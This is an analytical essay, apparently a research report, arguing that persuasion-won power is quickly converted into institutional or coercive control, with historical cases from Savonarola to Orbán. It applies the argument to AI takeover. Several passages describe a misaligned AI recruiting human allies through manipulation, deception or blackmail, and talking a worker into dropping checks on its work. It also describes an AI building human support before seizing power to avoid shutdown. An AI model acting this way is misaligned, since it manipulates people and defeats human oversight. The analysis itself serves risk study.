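# How influence won by persuasion is turned into control by force and institutions

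## The argument in four premises

People gain power over others by convincing them or by compelling them. A party that wins an election, a preacher with a large following and an adviser whom a minister trusts all have persuasion-won influence, which is power that depends on other people being convinced. A government that can jail people who disobey has coercive control, which is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it. People can take away persuasion-won influence by changing their minds, as when voters lose faith in a party and vote it out. Coercive control doesn't depend on their agreement, so a prisoner stays in jail even if he loses faith in his jailer.

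Political thinkers have written for centuries about how rulers turn popularity into force. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took up the question more recently, because many of them think a takeover through persuasion would be easier to undo than one through weapons or sabotage. Persuaded people can later change their minds, which would not reverse the damage from a released pathogen or a wrecked power grid. This is much less reassuring if whoever wins supporters can quickly use them to gain control that outlasts their support.

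The case against relying on it has four premises:

1. People can at first withdraw the influence that someone has won by persuading them.
2. Those who win such influence usually convert it, and quickly. They use it to gain control that no longer depends on anyone staying convinced.
3. Conversion removes the reversibility. People who change their minds afterwards can no longer end the power they granted, or can end it only at a much higher price.
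4. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could do the same with the help of people it had persuaded, and perhaps faster than human politicians manage.

If all four premises hold, people have little time to correct a mistake. Let N be the time they need to notice that they have trusted the wrong leader or machine, A the time they need to act on it by ordinary means, and C the time it takes to convert influence into control. Ordinary correction works only if N + A is less than C. Suppose voters need a year to see that they misjudged a president and must then wait three more for an election. They will be too late if the president controls the election commission after two years, but if that takes ten years, the president must face them twice first. According to the argument, C is usually small and an AI might shrink it further. Persuasion also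 increases N, because people who are still being persuaded will be slow to notice anything wrong.

A reader can accept part of this argument and reject the rest. Premise 2 makes one claim about how often popular leaders convert their influence into control and another about how quickly they do it, and the first could be true without the second. If most leaders took fifteen years, their opponents would have several chances to stop them. Premise 3 is a matter of degree, because very few governments have been wholly impossible to remove. Premise 4 is an argument by analogy, so it has all the weaknesses of the human record as well as those of the analogy itself.

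### The terms

Persuasion is getting people to believe or want something so that they act on it of their own accord, as when a resident of a block of flats convinces her neighbours that the lift needs replacing and they elect her chair of the residents' association. The word covers both honest argument and deception. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers a stronger form, the ability to influence people so strongly that they may change their minds even against their own interests. The important point for the four premises is that power won by persuasion lasts only as long as the belief does, whether or not the means were fair.

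Coercion works whatever people believe. A driver whose car has a clamp on its wheel pays the fine even if he thinks it is absurd. States coerce through their enforcers, meaning the police, soldiers and intelligence staff who carry out orders to use force.

Institutional control lies between the two. It means deciding what courts, prosecutors, election bodies, ministries and news media do, through appointments, rules and money. In the block of flats, the chair has this control if she picks the people who count the ballots, hears the complaints herself and edits the newsletter. Nobody is threatened, but a neighbour who wants to remove her has to go through her or people she picked.

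Conversion is the step from the first situation to one of the others. The chair who won her post over the lift uses her majority to pass a rule that only the chair may call an election. She then remains chair even if the whole building turns against her. Reversibility is how likely it is that the people subject to a power can end it, how soon, and with how much difficulty or expense. A tenant on a monthly lease can leave within weeks for the price of hiring a van, whereas one who has signed for five years may have to buy his way out or go to court. His position is less reversible but not irreversible, since he can still leave, and most political cases are like this.

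The last two terms are "misaligned AI" and "human ally." Suppose a company sets up a customer-service chatbot to solve people's problems, but its training rewarded it for closed complaints, so it learned to talk customers out of complaining. That chatbot is a misaligned AI on a small scale. A human ally is a person who acts for an AI's ends, knowingly or not, because the AI has persuaded them. For example, an office worker is an ally if his software assistant convinces him that the monthly check of its work wastes everyone's time and he gets his manager to drop the check, even though he thinks he is only saving time.

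Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, defines possible "human allies" more broadly, including people whom AI systems win over by manipulation and deception, by sincere promises of good treatment later, or by blackmail. A blackmailed official obeys out of fear, so by the definitions here the AI has coerced him, and changing his mind about it would not free him. Other people need no persuading. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some individuals may seek to remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons as their emotional attachments to the systems grow stronger, though it is very uncertain how common such motives are. Such a person is an ally only if the system's own persuasion led them to this, which will often be hard to determine.

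### What conversion is not

Winning more supporters is not conversion. A party that goes from 40 to 60 per cent of the vote gains power, but it holds that power on the same terms as before, and the same voters can take all of it back. Growth can make conversion easier, for instance by delivering the majority needed for a constitutional change. It can also continue for decades without conversion, as it does for most successful parties in stable democracies.

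A coup by people who never had popular support is also a different process, because they had no influence won by persuasion to convert. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, contrasts two kinds of coup in Filan's interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, senior officers order units to seize important buildings and declare themselves the new government. In what he calls an executive coup, the person seizing power is already head of state and has legitimacy. That leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until no check remains, and it can be hard to say exactly when the old order ended. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

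Davidson treats "executive coup" and "self-coup" as the same thing. Here it is more useful to reserve "self-coup" for the rapid, illegal version, in which a leader already in office seizes extra power all at once, and to use "conversion" for both that and the slow route through legislation. The Nazi party mixed the two in Germany in 1933, when it went from winning votes to commanding the police within months.

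Control by force can sometimes be reversed, as one of Davidson's cases shows. After a military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction spread so widely that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but they also needed a functioning country, which required the cooperation of people who no longer wished to give it. Premise 3 requires only that coercive control be a good deal less reversible than influence won by persuasion.

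### Armed and unarmed prophets

The oldest clear statement of the argument is in chapter 6 of *The Prince*, which the Florentine diplomat Niccolò Machiavelli wrote around 1513. The chapter is about founders, men who rose to rule by their own ability and set up a new order, such as Moses, Cyrus, Romulus and Theseus. Machiavelli argues that everyone who did well under the old order fights a founder hard, while those who might do well under the new one defend him half-heartedly. They hold back partly because they fear opponents who have the law on their side, and partly because people do not really believe in a new thing until they have had long experience of it.

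Machiavelli asks whether a founder must rely on asking others or can use force. In his account, founders who can only ask always fail, and those with force of their own are rarely in danger. He concludes that "all armed prophets have conquered, and the unarmed ones have been destroyed." His reason is that people are changeable, and it is easy to persuade them of something but hard to keep them persuaded. A founder must therefore arrange matters so that when people stop believing, he can make them believe by force. An armed prophet also persuades, and may do so no better than an unarmed one, but he has force ready before the belief runs out.

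His unarmed prophet is Girolamo Savonarola, a Dominican friar from Ferrara whose sermons in Florence drew crowds so large that he had to move to the cathedral. In 1494 a French army entered Italy and the Florentines drove out the ruling Medici family. Savonarola had foretold a scourge from abroad, and he seemed to have been right. For the next three years or so he was the most powerful man in the city. He held no office, because a cleric without citizenship could not, but a party of his followers steered his programme through the councils. They created a Great Council where every citizen in good standing could vote, and they passed severe laws on morals. Bands of boys organised by one of his lieutenants patrolled the streets against immodest dress. At his urging the government also passed a law of appeal to limit the long-standing use of exile and execution against political opponents, tools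 he would have kept for himself if he had been set on turning his influence into control by force.

Pope Alexander VI, angry that Florence would not join his league against the French, banned Savonarola from preaching, excommunicated him in May 1497 and threatened to place the city under a church ban. In April 1498 a rival preacher proposed a trial by fire to test the friar's claim to speak for God. The trial ended in farce, public opinion turned against him, and on 23 May the authorities hanged and burned him in the main square. Machiavelli argues that Savonarola fell because the multitude stopped believing in him and he had no means of holding the believers firm or compelling the rest.

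That explanation fits the facts, though it leaves out the pope, who had been working against Savonarola for years and could threaten every Florentine along with him. The Great Council, which Savonarola had helped to build, also survived him and kept meeting until the Medici returned in 1512. He did not control the council, so it could continue without him but could not save him.

Chapter 6 is thin evidence. Four founders, at least two of them legendary, cannot establish a rule about all prophets, and choosing cases from among famous founders leaves out the armed men who failed. Machiavelli describes one in the next chapter. Cesare Borgia had soldiers, allies and no scruples, but lost nearly everything when his father the pope died and he fell ill in the same weeks. Chapter 5 contains a stronger objection to premise 3. Machiavelli warns there that a city used to freedom never forgets it, citing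 Pisa, which rose at the first opportunity after a hundred years under Florentine rule. He thought force could hold such a city only if the conqueror ruined it or went to live there. The mechanism he describes survives these objections. Belief decays, and a ruler who can foresee this has a reason to prepare for it while he is still popular. That reason makes premise 2 plausible even before anyone has counted cases, since the best time to convert influence into control is before people begin to withdraw their support.

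### From the friar to the machine

The view that persuasion is the milder danger shows in how AI companies classify risks, although the evidence is indirect. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI explained that a tracked risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds unconvincing. OpenAI does not specify in that passage which criterion persuasion fails to meet. If it was the last, premises 2 and 3 directly counter this reasoning, because influence that its holder can convert into control within months may become irremediable even though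 no single act of persuasion is.

Google, by contrast, added a category for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as an exploratory capability level. Premise 4 concerns a model with aims of its own rather than misuse by people. Such a model must not only be able to persuade but also be disposed to use that ability against human intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets this second condition for loss-of-control scenarios in general. The premise therefore covers only what a misaligned AI could do, not how likely such an AI is.

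Writers who do imagine such a system tend to give persuasion a supporting role. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they could subtly manipulate people. Human allies matter in his account because they can help AI systems get to that point. Bengio's paper starts from the premise that a rogue AI would need people, because it would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. The AI might use social media to sway elections towards more data centres and lighter regulation, or offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help. Working through a dictator would be quicker because he already controls force and institutions, so the AI would have only one person to win over.

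*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* is the closest match to the four premises. The essay describes an AI that can shape beliefs at scale but cannot yet seize physical infrastructure without a serious risk of being detected and shut down. It argues that the sensible strategy for such an AI is to build a broad base of human support first and seek physical power later. The author calls the idea "very uncertain". AI progress would have to stall for a long time at this middle level, and one system would have to be well ahead of its rivals, since otherwise some competitor would probably take a faster route. The author rated the second condition two on a scale where ten is most favourable to the threat.

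Savonarola could hold no office in Florence, so everything he achieved there depended on citizens who believed him. An AI likewise cannot sit on a court or hold a general's commission, so its human allies would at first hold any institutional control it gained. Premise 4 therefore contains two claims. The allies would have to secure their own position against the public, as human politicians sometimes do, and the AI would have to secure its position against the allies. Allies who had captured a state could still turn on the AI, using a government's resources. So the premise requires either that the allies stay persuaded or that the AI gains some form of control that doesn't depend on them.

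## Why influence won by persuasion can be taken back

Savonarola's trial by fire failed on 7 April 1498. A crowd attacked his convent the next day, and the government had arrested him by the following morning. According to Premise 1, people can take power back, at least at first, from anyone whose power depends on persuading them, though they usually do so by election rather than by force. The premise could fail if people lack the means to withdraw their support or don't use them. Political theorists have written mostly about the means. The evidence on whether people use them comes mainly from survey experiments and is less encouraging.

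### Why rulers need other people's opinions

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, David Hume wondered why the few govern the many so easily when the many are physically stronger. He concluded that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion", even under the harshest governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects about like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks (the slave soldiers of the Egyptian army) or his praetorian guard "like men, by their opinion."

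Hume used "opinion" to mean both the belief that a government is useful and no easily available alternative would be better, and the belief that certain people have a right to rule or a right to what they own. He thought that fear could not replace these beliefs, because a tyrant acting alone can physically hurt only the few people near him. Everyone else fears him because they expect others to carry out his orders, so his hold on each subject depends on what that subject thinks the others believe. A ruler can therefore stay in power after people stop believing in him, as long as each person assumes the others still believe.

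If Hume is right, coercive control also depends on opinion, but fewer people's opinions count. An elected president needs the good opinion of millions of voters, whereas the sultan needed that of some thousands of soldiers, who might stay loyal only because he paid them. Turning influence into control thus shrinks the group that has to stay convinced, and the people outside it lose their say. Hume's argument fully supports premise 1 but limits premise 3, because even a tyrant can lose his guards' loyalty.

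Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, drew practical conclusions from the same idea. He argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers generate no power themselves. They need people to accept their authority, run their offices, supply their money and punish on their behalf. The population and the many institutions that do these things can refuse. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Workers went on general strike, many civil servants ignored his orders and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up after four days, although his troops still held the city.

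Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, separated power from violence more sharply than Hume or Sharp did. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1969) describes power as something that exists when people act together and lasts only as long as they do. Violence needs implements, and it doesn't depend on numbers or opinions. A few people with machine guns can therefore overcome a crowd, but they can't run a country with them. Arendt argued that an invader therefore quickly looks for local people to govern through. Her example was Czechoslovakia in 1968, where unarmed citizens confronted Soviet tanks. She thought an invader could still dominate such a country, though with difficulty, and the Soviets did. In April 1969 the Czechoslovak Communist Party replaced its reforming leader with Gustáv Husák, who accepted the occupation, and Soviet troops stayed for another two decades.

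### Four conditions for withdrawal

Hume, Sharp and Arendt all describe what people can do together. A clerk who stops obeying by herself loses her job, and the government carries on. For a population to take back the power it has granted, four things have to happen:

1. Enough people change their minds about whoever holds the power.
2. They learn that enough others have changed their minds too.
3. Some channel exists through which changed minds count, such as a vote, a court case or a refusal to work.
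4. Enforcers do not stop them from using it.

In Florence all four came together within two days. The crowd in the square saw the trial fail and saw each other's anger, the city government was ready to arrest the friar, and he had no soldiers. Usually at least one of the four is missing. Opponents of a government may be a majority for years without knowing it, especially if the ruler controls the news. Even a majority that knows its size needs an election or a strike to have an effect, and soldiers may break the strike.

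N, the time people need to notice a mistake, includes changing their minds and finding out what others think. A is the time they need to reach a working channel and use it. An honest election with a secret ballot shortens much of this. Voters don't need to know beforehand what their neighbours think, because they learn it from the count, and nobody can punish them for a vote that nobody saw. But elections are infrequent, so A may still be several years.

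### Why a ruler can survive a discontented majority

Learning about others matters because people who resist alone suffer for it and achieve nothing. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In his model, a ruler can wrong one of two groups and stay in power unless both resist.

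In this invented example, a country consists of farmers and townspeople, and each group has wealth worth 10. The ruler seizes 4 from the farmers. The townspeople have lost nothing yet, but a ruler who gets away with this may rob them next, and they count that danger as a loss of 2. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the ruler falls, the farmers recover their property and the danger to the townspeople ends. If only one resists, it loses 1 and nothing else changes. Each cell lists the farmers' result first, then the townspeople's.

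| | Townspeople stay quiet | Townspeople resist |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers stay quiet | 6, 8 | 6, 7 |
| Farmers resist | 5, 8 | 9, 9 |

If both groups resisted, the farmers would have 9 instead of 6, and the townspeople 9 instead of 8. But if each group expects the other to stay quiet, resisting would only make it poorer, so both stay quiet. These expectations are enough to keep the ruler in power even though no one in the country supports him, which illustrates Hume's point about presumed opinion.

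The townspeople also need more reassurance than the farmers. Resisting gives the farmers 9 if the townspeople join them and 5 if they don't, while staying quiet gives them a certain 6. The farmers should therefore resist if they think the chance that the townspeople will join them is above one quarter. Resisting gives the townspeople 9 or 7, against a certain 8 for staying quiet, so they should resist only if they think the farmers are more likely than not to join them. The townspeople, whom the ruler has not yet harmed, are therefore harder to bring in, and he needs only one group to hold back.

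Now suppose the ruler gives the townspeople 2 of the 4 he took. They then have 10 if they stay quiet and at most 9 if they resist, so they stay quiet however sure they are that the farmers will resist. Better information therefore can't save the farmers. The farmers would gain 3 from a successful revolt, so they could promise the townspeople a bigger reward afterward, but the townspeople would have to trust that promise, while the ruler has already paid.

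A secret ballot removes most of what a group risks by resisting the ruler. If that risk were zero, both groups in the original table should vote against the ruler, whatever the other group does. The ruler can still win the townspeople over with a large enough gift, so elections protect against fear much better than against favours.

Weingast concludes that democracy lasts only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, and they will if they expect both groups to react to a violation. Groups are more likely to react together if they have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, and a well-known law can supply that agreement. Dragu and Polborn (2013) extend the idea from citizens to the administrators who carry out a government's orders. If everyone knows the gist of the human rights laws, and knows that everyone else knows it, an official ordered to violate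 them can expect colleagues to refuse as well, so refusing is less risky. The same mechanism could work among soldiers, though they face harsher punishment if they refuse and the others obey. This mechanism also gives a ruler a reason to change the law or make it vaguer before he violates its spirit.

### Whether voters punish their own side

Polarization, the distance between political camps, can do the work of the ruler's gift. Supporters of a party get policies they want when it governs, and they lose them if they vote it out for breaking democratic rules. Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, has built an explanation of democratic decline on this. With Matthew Graham he also expressed it as a formula in *Democracy in America?* (2020), by Graham and Svolik. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

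−a(x − y)² − dM

where x is the policy the voter likes best, y is the candidate's policy, and a is how much the voter cares about the difference. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and d is how much the voter cares about that. Suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, a is 1 and d is 6. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the one at 6 would normally win everyone above 5. If he takes an undemocratic position, he loses everyone between 5 and 6.5. Put the candidates at 2 and 8 and the same offence costs him only the voters between 5 and 5.5. The voters care about democracy exactly as much as before, but the alternative has become worse for them.

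Graham and Svolik tested this on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal details, and in some pairs gave one candidate an undemocratic position. One candidate wanted to cut the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party. Others said that a governor from their own party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed, or should prosecute journalists who accused the governor of misconduct without revealing their sources.

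In Graham and Svolik's experiment, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 per cent to 38.3. But random assignment had produced many unusual candidates, such as Democrats with conservative policies, which made it easy for voters to switch. When Graham and Svolik kept only the contests between a Democrat and a Republican whose policies differed in the usual direction, the loss fell to 3.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5, so the data are consistent with either no penalty or a fairly large one.

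Party loyalty explains much of the drop. In contests between the parties, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had done anything undemocratic, and 54.8 per cent did when their own candidate had, so about one in eight of those loyal voters defected. Strong partisans were less than half as likely to punish a candidate of their own party as respondents who leaned towards the other party. Most respondents knew, at least in the abstract, that the practices were undemocratic, since the great majority had correctly rated them that way one to three weeks earlier.

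A candidate who loses 3.5 points to the opponent has their lead cut by about 7 points. Graham and Svolik calculated that the margin of victory was smaller than that in only 5.1 per cent of US House districts in 2016 and 15.2 per cent in 2018. On those figures, most House members could have taken one of these positions openly and kept their seats. The 3.5-point estimate is too imprecise to rely on much by itself, but many seats would stay safe even under the first, larger estimate.

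Graham and Svolik also looked for the pattern in a real election. On the eve of Montana's special election for the House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from the *Guardian*. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so the researchers could compare how absentee and election-day votes had changed since 2016. Gianforte appears to have lost about 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault, mostly in moderate precincts, with little or no loss in strongly Republican ones. He won by 50.2 per cent to 44.1. In a review of the study, the Polarization Research Lab, a group that studies partisan hostility, points out that the analysis covers five of Montana's 56 counties and that nobody knows whether voters saw the attack as an offence against democracy or simply as violence. The lab also notes that Graham and Svolik had not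 registered their analysis plan in advance.

*When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue* (Svolik, 2020) reports similar behaviour in Venezuela, where an elected government had spent years weakening its opponents. In a survey experiment, voters there also gave up democratic principles for their party's sake, and stronger partisans did so more readily. This suggests the behaviour is not limited to a single country with two entrenched parties.

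### Whether voters notice

These experiments leave open whether people forgive a violation or fail to see one. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan argues that they fail to see it. He surveyed a main sample of 3,331 Americans in October and November 2020. Each read four short descriptions of an unnamed senator's behaviour. In one, the senator hosted a dinner for a group that wanted either less or more immigration. In the undemocratic version, he also promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. Another senator proposed lower taxes and less spending on unemployment benefits, and in the undemocratic version also wanted to bar trade union leaders from running for Congress for ten years. The left-wing counterpart wanted higher taxes and, in the undemocratic version, a ban on business leaders running. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, whether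 the behaviour made the country less or more democratic.

Respondents' politics shaped even their view of ordinary acts. The most left-wing and most right-wing tenth rated an ordinary act by their own side about one point higher on average than an equivalent act by the other side, a quarter of the largest gap the scale allows. About 48 per cent of right-wing respondents said that ordinary left-wing behaviour made the country "much less democratic," and 46 per cent of left-wing respondents said the same of ordinary right-wing behaviour. On average, people rated undemocratic acts lower than ordinary ones, but they rated an undemocratic act by their own side about as democratic as an ordinary act by their opponents, and sometimes more so.

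Krishnarajan repeated the central part in 22 democracies in February 2021, with more than 28,000 respondents, and found the same bias in all of them. It was stronger in countries where democracy had recently declined and weaker in old, well-functioning democracies. Biased voters may let leaders damage democracy, or leaders who damage democracy may teach their supporters to excuse it. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

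His result is compatible with Graham and Svolik's. A person can agree in August that politicians shouldn't shut critical reporters out of press conferences, and in September think it reasonable when a politician she likes does it to reporters she distrusts. But which process dominates affects how easily influence can be taken back. Voters who knowingly accept a violation of democracy to get policies they want may switch if a rival offers similar policies without the violation. Voters who don't see a violation don't have that reason to switch, and N, the time they need to notice, could become very long.

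A third explanation, from Alia Braley and colleagues in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, is that people accept violations by their own side partly because they expect the other side to undermine democracy first. Like the farmers and townspeople, each group acts on a guess about the other. If the guess is too pessimistic, accurate information about opponents could restore some of the public's willingness to punish its own leaders.

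A 2025 study suggests that persuasion can also make voters less tolerant of undemocratic candidates. *Choosing Democracy over Party* recruited more than 41,000 people in 33 countries through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and showed them either short videos about the benefits of democracy or an unrelated video. Polarized people are less likely to choose a democratic candidate from a party they dislike, and the videos weakened that tendency. People who respond to an advertisement may be easier to persuade than other voters, and what people choose in a survey just after watching a video is a weak guide to how they will vote months later.

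### How reversible it is at first

Where elections work, voters can easily and safely take back influence that was won by persuasion, and they often do, for reasons such as rising prices and scandals. Experiments have tested whether an attack on democratic rules is enough by itself to make supporters leave, and it usually isn't. Respondents in Graham and Svolik's study punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs or underpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions. A popular leader who starts to turn influence into control should therefore expect to lose some votes over it, which could decide a close race but would seldom matter when he is well ahead.

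Graham and Svolik's survey used invented candidates and mild offences, which limits how far its findings apply. They chose small violations because modern leaders tend to proceed by small steps, and an open seizure of power might provoke a much stronger reaction. But the invented candidates had no devoted followers, and a leader who has them may lose even fewer supporters. Premise 1 is true of what people can do while elections, courts and strikes still work. It gives much less assurance that they will do it in time, because voters find the first steps of conversion easiest to excuse.

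## Capturing courts, election rules and news media by law

Many of the early steps that voters excuse are laws. A parliament adds seats to a court, lowers judges' retirement age or redraws voting districts, and each change looks like ordinary legislation passed by elected representatives. A leader with a popular majority can gain much control over institutions this way before deploying any soldiers.

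Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this process "executive aggrandizement". An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, making it harder for the opposition to challenge him. Each change is put to a vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can say that the people asked for it. Bermeo contrasts this with the self-coup. She counts five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

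Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes much the same conduct and adds a motive. Her autocratic legalists use an election victory and a stream of new laws to dismantle the limits on government because they mean to stay in office indefinitely. Her term is harder to apply than Bermeo's because observers have to infer the motive, often before the leader has done anything an ordinary ambitious politician wouldn't do.

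Laws that give a leader control of courts, election rules and news media can remove, one at a time, the conditions that let people withdraw their support. Control of courts and election rules makes it harder for people who have turned against the leader to have any effect. Control of the news media makes people slower to change their minds and keeps them from finding out how many others already have. The leader can do all this without winning over the police or the army.

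### Hungary, 2010 to 2013

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary's April 2010 election, which gave them 68 per cent of the seats. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend the constitution in a single vote, so the alliance could do this without any other party's support. Orbán had also been prime minister from 1998 to 2002, but according to Scheppele his coalition partners at the time would not support his more radical plans.

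Hungary's Constitutional Court could strike down laws, and it was one of Viktor Orbán's first targets. Until July 2010, a committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated its judges, so a government needed some agreement from its opponents. Fidesz then made each party's share of the committee match its share of seats in parliament, which let Fidesz nominate and elect judges alone. That autumn the court struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay. Parliament responded by removing the court's power to review most tax and budget laws.

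In 2011 Hungary's parliament raised the number of constitutional judges from 11 to 15, and Fidesz chose the new ones. It also let individuals bring complaints to the court, which meant far more cases and so a legitimate reason to add judges. Turkey's government had made the same changes a year earlier. Scheppele writes that critics in both countries couldn't tell whether the leader was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. By her count, Orbán still took three years to capture the Hungarian court. In March 2013 parliament amended the constitution again, cancelling the force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and forbidding it to judge the content of constitutional amendments.

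Hungary's Fidesz government changed much of the leadership of the ordinary courts by lowering the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 in January 2012. Hungarian judges rise by seniority, so the oldest ones ran the courts, and the forced retirements opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The Constitutional Court, which Fidesz did not yet fully control, struck the rule down in July 2012, and in November the Court of Justice of the European Union found that it discriminated by age. By then a new judicial office, whose head parliament had elected to a nine-year term, had filled many of the vacancies. Judges who won their cases could return to the bench but had no guarantee of regaining their presidencies.

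Parliament had meanwhile adopted a new constitution in April 2011, with votes from the governing side only. It came into force the following January and left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. Halmai (2012), in *Towards an illiberal democracy*, objected that this let the government make its economic and social policy hard to change. If Fidesz's opponents had then won an election with 55 per cent of the seats, they could have formed a government but not changed the cardinal laws or replaced officials whom the last parliament had appointed for nine or twelve years. Fidesz would therefore have lost much less power in an election defeat than before. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012) wrote in *Disabling the constitution* that Fidesz had given itself the greatest possible freedom while "entrenching their power, their policies and their people".

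The new election law of December 2011 cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, redrew every district and abolished the second round of voting, in which opposition voters could have united behind one candidate. Votes for losing candidates already counted towards the national share-out of seats, which had helped small parties by compensating them for the districts they lost. The new law also counted the winner's surplus votes. For example, if the governing party's candidate gets 20,000 votes in a district, one from the left gets 15,000 and one from the far right gets 10,000, the losers' votes go to their parties' national lists. The governing party takes the seat and also adds 4,999 votes to its list, the ones it didn't need to beat the runner-up.

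In April 2014 Fidesz's vote fell to 45 per cent, but it kept 67 per cent of the seats. The new election rules only partly explain this. Hungary's earlier system had also heavily favoured the biggest party, giving the Socialists 54 per cent of the seats with a third of the vote in 1994, and in 2014 Orbán's opponents were split between the left and the far right. But Orbán needed two-thirds of the seats to keep changing the constitution, and he held that majority by a single seat, so even a small advantage from the rules mattered. International observers also concluded that campaign rules, biased news coverage and the mixing of party and state had given Fidesz an undue advantage.

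Between July and December 2010, Hungary's parliament created a single media authority with power to license broadcasters and fine outlets of every kind. Parliament elects the five members of the authority's council for nine years by a two-thirds vote, and in 2010 all five were Fidesz nominees.

The inequality N + A < C failed for a Hungarian who regretted her vote in 2011. She had noticed quickly, but the next election was in 2014, so A was about three years. C was shorter. The policy analyst Zsuzsanna Szelényi writes in Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) that Hungary's constitutional order had disintegrated within three years of the 2010 election. By 2014 the governing party had written the election law and chosen the media regulator and most of the judges who would hear complaints about either. Voters removed Orbán in April 2026, after sixteen years.

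Some people who might have resisted earlier had trouble identifying a moment to do so. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied sixteen countries and argue that small steps divide and disorient oppositions. In Hungary, many of the steps were also dull, such as changes to the composition of a nominating committee, which few people will protest.

*The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018) describes a "constitutional counter-revolution" that brought back neither the one-party state nor the police state. The government still put pressure on individuals. Scheppele describes opponents of such leaders losing their jobs, or losing their premises over small technical violations, and business owners receiving offers they could not refuse. The victims understand this as coercion, but few courts will treat it as a breach of their rights.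 More than half a million people left Hungary, though nobody knows how many went for political reasons.

### Courts in Caracas and San Salvador

Orbán could be patient because he had a two-thirds majority and four years to use it. Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela, had neither in 2004. His supporters had written a new constitution in 1999, in an assembly where they held 95 per cent of the seats after winning 60 per cent of the vote. But by 2004, judges appointed under that constitution had begun to rule against him, his majority in the National Assembly was slim, and his opponents were collecting signatures for a referendum to remove him.

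In May 2004 Venezuela's assembly passed a law that raised the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and allowed a simple majority of deputies to fill the seats. In December it appointed 17 judges, twelve to the new seats and five to vacancies. On an evenly split court of 20, adding twelve loyal judges would give the government a majority of 22 to ten without dismissing anyone. The government had a grievance against the court, which in 2002 had refused to put on trial four officers accused of leading a coup that briefly removed Chávez from office.

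President Nayib Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats in El Salvador's Legislative Assembly in February 2021, exactly two-thirds. On 1 May, the night the new assembly first met, its deputies dismissed all five judges of the supreme court's constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and appointed replacements. The constitution allows two-thirds of the assembly to dismiss judges, but only for causes specified by law, and the deputies held no hearing to establish any. The judges ruled that their dismissal was unconstitutional, but the assembly ignored the ruling. In September the new judges decided that a president could run for a second term in a row, which most Salvadoran lawyers had believed the constitution forbade. Bukele ran in 2024 and won with about 85 per cent of the vote.

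In this report's terms, this case comes close to a self-coup against one branch of the state, carried out by a vote. It doesn't fit neatly under executive aggrandizement, which Bermeo describes as gradual and legal, because it was quick and the chamber with authority to rule on its legality found it illegal. It also shows how a simple head start in seats can shrink C to almost nothing for a single institution, although Bukele had already been president for nearly two years and had faced an assembly controlled by his opponents.

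El Salvador is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it appears. The new judges allowed a very popular president to stay on the ballot, but he has not yet needed them to keep him in office against the voters' wishes. Nobody knows how well they could do that if Salvadorans turned against him. The fall in Fidesz's vote between 2010 and 2014 is stronger evidence, because some Hungarians had already changed their minds about the party.

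### What it costs to silence the press

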